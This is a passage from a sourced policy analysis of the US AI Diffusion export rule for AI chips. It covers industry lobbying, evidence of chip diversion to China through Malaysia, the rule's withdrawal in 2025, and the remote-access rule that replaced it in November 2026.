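Patel and colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, meaning that it served companies it was supposed to regulate. The rule did give these companies advantages over smaller and foreign competitors. In January, Glueck had complained that the rule's supporters in government were presenting it as protection for US hyperscalers, and replied, "we don't need a ride". But a company can benefit from a rule without having shaped it, and Microsoft later asked the government to remove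 some of the rule's central limits.

The revision Smith proposed would have suited Microsoft even better, because it would have removed the limit that threatened the company's plans in Malaysia and kept security standards that smaller rivals would have found harder to meet. If Oracle was already far over the limits, it had more reason to want the whole rule scrapped. These are inferences from the companies' interests. Both companies justified their requests by citing national security and competition with China, and may well have believed those arguments too.

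### Was diversion a real problem?

In January 2025 Glueck called concerns about diversion "unfounded". He argued that companies tightly controlled the supply of GPUs, and that cloud providers monitored the chips in their data centres and earned money from them. He wrote that nobody could secretly remove large numbers of chips from an American cloud company. Smith, by contrast, wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve legitimate exports faster and act against unlawful diversion.

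Evidence of diversion already existed when Glueck wrote. In late 2024, BIS inspectors found advanced chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. They took this as a sign that the chips might be on their way to China, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report that draws on a Financial Times investigation.

In the year from December 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported $4.6 billion of products from Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The US government had put Inspur on its export blacklist in 2023, but not Aivres. People familiar with the trade told the Financial Times that many of the chips ended up in China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, wrote more cautiously that Megaspeed had rented chips to Chinese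 companies and "may also have" smuggled some. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025.

US prosecutors have brought four chip-smuggling cases since 2025, involving shell companies, false paperwork and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

Trade statistics suggest a larger total. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 107,000 H100s, or fewer after subtracting the cost of the rest of each server. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, since countries' trade records often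 disagree for other reasons.

Glueck's argument holds up best for data centres that American cloud companies run themselves. The Megaspeed case involved a server maker and a foreign cloud company. But he dismissed the concern for GPU supply chains in general, and the evidence is against him there. Controlling the hardware also does not prevent Chinese companies from renting it. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

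The Megaspeed case is also a problem for Smith's proposal. Inspectors found the boxed chips before or around the start of the $4.6 billion of imports, so better detection alone would not have been enough. Strict vetting might have stopped the sales if officials had acted on the inspection findings. The country cap would have been a second barrier, because the imports were worth about three times as much as the H100s that Malaysia could have received under its basic cap. Feldgoise warned in 2025 that loosening controls on other countries would probably undermine the effort against smuggling to China. Smith did not address this risk when he asked the government to drop the caps.

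## Did the campaign bring about the withdrawal, and how did the companies react?

The companies' campaign probably contributed to the withdrawal, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive. The Trump administration had its own reasons for dropping the rule, and Gulf governments were also pressing for looser limits. Nvidia celebrated the decision, while Microsoft was still asking for a revised rule that kept the security standards. The formal repeal came 18 months later as part of a new export rule, which suited American cloud companies better than it suited Nvidia.

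### From publication to withdrawal

The lobbying of December 2024 and January 2025 did not stop Biden's officials from publishing the rule, but it may have delayed the compliance date. Horowitz believed that industry's concerns were behind the longer timetable. If he was right, companies gained about two months. Under the draft schedule, they would have had to comply from mid-March, well before the withdrawal. Trump's officials could have postponed that date, but they would have had to act much sooner.

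In April, a few days before the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) filed its comments, seven Republican senators led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked him to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before companies had to comply. *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the office of Senator Roger Wicker, gives the full text. The senators argued that buyers in Tier 2 would turn to China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes", and that technology companies there might develop AI systems outside the reach of US export controls. They also objected that Israel was in Tier 2.

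Their request was close to Oracle's, and Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and the trade associations had all made the same argument about China. They made an important error in writing that only Tier 1 countries would have access to American technology, even though they then described the limits on how much of it Tier 2 countries could buy. They did not mention smuggling, one of the main reasons for the rule.

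On 7 May, news broke that the administration would scrap the rule. A BIS spokesperson called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*. The Commerce Department also called the rule "unenforceable", SiliconANGLE reported in *After backlash, US scraps Biden administration's curb on AI chip exports* (2025). On 13 May, BIS began rescinding the rule and told enforcement officials not to apply it, two days before companies were due to comply, according to Morrison Foerster.

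### Who wanted to keep it?

Anthropic was the most prominent AI company to support the rule. In a statement on 30 April 2025, it asked the administration to keep the framework and tighten part of it. It wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit on the chips that Tier 2 buyers could receive without a licence, because smugglers might exploit small orders. But it also supported letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington.

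Anthropic cited cases of smugglers hiding processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packing graphics cards with live lobsters. Nvidia told CNBC that these were "tall tales" and that American companies should concentrate on innovation. The examples were poor evidence of large-scale diversion, because they involved a few boxes of components rather than enough servers to fill a data centre. But Nvidia's reply did not address the larger-scale diversion suspected in the Megaspeed case.

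Anthropic also had commercial interests in the rule. It competes with Chinese AI developers and needs large amounts of computing power, so limits on foreign buyers could have left more chips for companies like itself. These interests don't make its argument wrong, and Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't make its case against the rule wrong either.

### How much influence did the companies have?

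Officials explained the withdrawal in language much like the industry's. In December, the trade associations had doubted that BIS had the staff for a worldwide licensing system. The senators wrote in April that the rule would be hard to enforce, and in May the Commerce Department called it unenforceable. All three also complained about the rule's complexity or its burden on companies.

But the borrowing went in both directions. BIS said its replacement would ensure "American AI dominance", which is close to the wording of Trump's January executive order on AI. SIA had quoted that order in its comments, and the senators opened their letter by praising Trump's commitment to American dominance in technology. Lobbyists often put their requests in terms that officials already like, so similar wording is evidence of agreement but only weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

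Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025. The company said afterwards that they had discussed semiconductors and AI policy. The meeting gave Nvidia an opportunity to argue against the rule, but neither side published a detailed account, so it is not evidence that Nvidia changed Trump's mind.

Nvidia's access to the administration did not get it everything it wanted. In April, a month before the withdrawal, the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, and Huang later estimated the lost revenue at about $15 billion, according to *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs*, a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. If Nvidia had been able to dictate chip policy, it would presumably have stopped this restriction too. The two decisions are consistent with an administration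 that was willing, at that point, to tighten controls on China while loosening them for other countries.

Stronger evidence of Nvidia's influence comes from later events, which happened too late to explain the rule's withdrawal in May 2025. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Huang won Trump's approval in January 2026 to sell the more powerful H200 to China, subject to a third-party review before export. That approval concerned a different policy. Nvidia also gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, a donation that Huang acknowledged in October 2025 without naming the amount.

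### Other explanations for the withdrawal

The simplest alternative explanation is that Trump's officials wanted to replace a policy that their predecessors had issued in their last week. Axios described the rule as a "top target" for the new administration and for AI and chip companies. Replacing it also offered the administration bargaining power in trade talks, which the companies had not asked for. Officials were considering a global licensing regime with separate agreements between governments, and SiliconANGLE reported that countries might win better tariff terms by accepting chip restrictions. A published list of tiers and caps would have left less to negotiate. Microsoft, by contrast, wanted foreign customers to be sure of their supply, which is difficult if chip access depends on trade talks.

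Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were also "lobbying hard" for looser restrictions, according to Axios, and Trump was due to visit both the following week. On 13 May, the day BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule, Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest AI chips to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The timing suggests that the caps had become an obstacle to the president's diplomacy, but it does not distinguish the Gulf governments' influence from Nvidia's, because both wanted the same sales.

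Other countries had also complained. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the 2025 announcement came "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". The Commerce Department said on 13 May that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Smith had made a similar point about Poland in February, but foreign governments would have known their tier without Microsoft.

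The companies most plausibly helped by giving an administration already inclined to act ready arguments, support in Congress and, perhaps, an extra 60 days. It is impossible to tell from the public evidence whether Trump would have withdrawn the rule without them. He might instead have kept the rule's structure and moved some friendly countries into Tier 1, much as Microsoft had suggested.

### What Nvidia and Microsoft said afterwards

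Nvidia welcomed the administration's "leadership and new direction on AI policy". A spokesperson told SiliconANGLE that with the rule gone, America would have a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to lead the next industrial revolution". The spokesperson also promised American jobs and a smaller trade deficit, two of Trump's priorities. Nvidia still did not know what would replace the rule, or when.

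Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, the day after the government said it would scrap the rule. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he still asked the administration to remove the caps but keep "qualitative standards" for secure data centres, as he had in February. He had probably written this before the announcement.

Smith told the senators that Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries. He also said China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising to build data centres for them. He gave no figures for these offers, and Huawei had few chips to spare. He argued more broadly that countries tend to stay with the technology they adopt first, so even small Chinese projects might matter later.

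"All in all, the export control was a failure," Huang said on 21 May at Computex, a technology fair in Taipei. He called the assumptions behind the AI Diffusion rule "fundamentally flawed". As evidence, he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of Biden's presidency.

Huang was describing sales that had declined under the earlier controls on China. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion rule, so his figures are not evidence that it failed. They are indirectly relevant to the industry's prediction about Tier 2, because they suggest that customers cut off from American chips will buy local ones if they can. But China had its own chip designers and a government determined to support them, while Brazil or Poland would have had to import Chinese chips.

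BNN Bloomberg also reported that US officials had warned companies that month against using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. So the administration was trying to limit Huawei's market directly while making it easier for other countries to buy from Nvidia.

### Eighteen months without a formal repeal

The Commerce Department planned to publish a notice rescinding the rule "shortly", according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. It did not publish it until November 2026. In the meantime the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but officials did not enforce it.

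In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule. Agencies must submit rules to Congress before they take effect, and BIS had not submitted the announcement. On 12 May 2026 the GAO concluded that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the blanket order not to enforce was a rule. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the AI Diffusion rule was still legally in force. The government has five years to bring export cases, so companies that relied on the announcement faced some risk that a later administration would take a different view.

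NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that a lack of enforcement had created an opening for China-based companies to receive advanced chips at their sites abroad. The Commerce Department later issued guidance saying it would enforce licence requirements for these companies wherever they operated. It is unclear how many chips had reached them by then.

BIS had meanwhile tried to write a replacement. It sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. An administration official described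 the discussions as preliminary.

The draft casts some doubt on the idea that industry had won the argument in 2025. Trump's officials had rejected Biden's version of worldwide licensing, but less than a year later they were considering their own, which makes it less likely that they withdrew the AI Diffusion rule because they objected to global controls in principle. They may have cared more about controlling the terms and who negotiated them.

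The rule's withdrawal did not give Microsoft the predictability it wanted. In July 2026 Smith complained that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. He was talking about AI models, not chips. The government had used export controls to make Anthropic take two models off the market, and had then pressed OpenAI to delay another's public release. Smith thought officials were right to act on the security risk in Anthropic's case, but said they lacked suitable legal tools. He also repeated his argument from the chip debate that foreign customers would not buy American technology without "certainty of supply".

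### The rule that replaced it

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new interim final rule, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion rule and confirmed that it had "never been enforced" (Federal Register citation in Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The repeal removed the country tiers, the caps, the limits on validated cloud companies and the controls on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a few of the 2025 provisions, including the exception for shipping chips between manufacturers.

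The new rule has two main restrictions on chip exports. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another Tier 3 country. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This second requirement does not apply to chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter files reports.

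| | AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement by country | Worldwide, with exceptions | Earlier controls restored, plus five new countries |
| Total limit on chips per country | Yes, for Tier 2 | None |
| US cloud companies' own data centres abroad | 25% and 7% limits for UVEUs | No percentage limits; exempt from the five-country requirement if exporters report |
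| Renting computing power to Chinese companies | Limits mainly on training powerful models | Licence needed above 12 million TPP, except for commercial recommender systems |
| Closed model weights | Licence required for the most powerful | No specific control |
| Time before the main requirements applied | 120 days | None; 90 days for data centres already serving such customers to get a licence |

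Microsoft and Oracle gained most from the repeal. Microsoft's plans in Malaysia had probably been close to the 7% limit. Under the new rule, it can expand there without a percentage limit or a licence for each shipment, and it no longer has to meet the FedRAMP High standard. The exemption does not cover the earlier licence requirements that BIS restored for other countries, including parts of the Middle East.

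Nvidia's position is more mixed. It can sell to most of the world without caps, but it needs licences to sell to foreign cloud companies in five countries, including two of the main countries in the Megaspeed case. Its customers also have to check more closely who rents their chips. Before this rule, BIS did not consider renting out computing power an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. BIS had set out that position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014.

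Like Glueck's proposal, the new approach depends partly on who a data centre's customers are. But he wanted officials to regulate only the largest clusters, and 760 H100s is a small cluster by current standards. The government also ignored the industry's main complaint about procedure. BIS again issued a rule before taking public comments, this time citing its powers under the 2018 export control law to skip advance notice, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

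Politics may have affected the timing. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, amid a controversy over a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the controversy. But officials had been working on a replacement since at least February, so the controversy can't account for the whole rule. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump pressed its board to do so.

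Republican lawmakers wanted stricter controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the Commerce rule as "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). After Huang's return, Senator Tom Cotton said he had long warned the administration about China obtaining chips through "both smuggling and remote access", Reuters reported in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026). Jake Sullivan had used almost the same words in January 2025 to defend the AI Diffusion rule.
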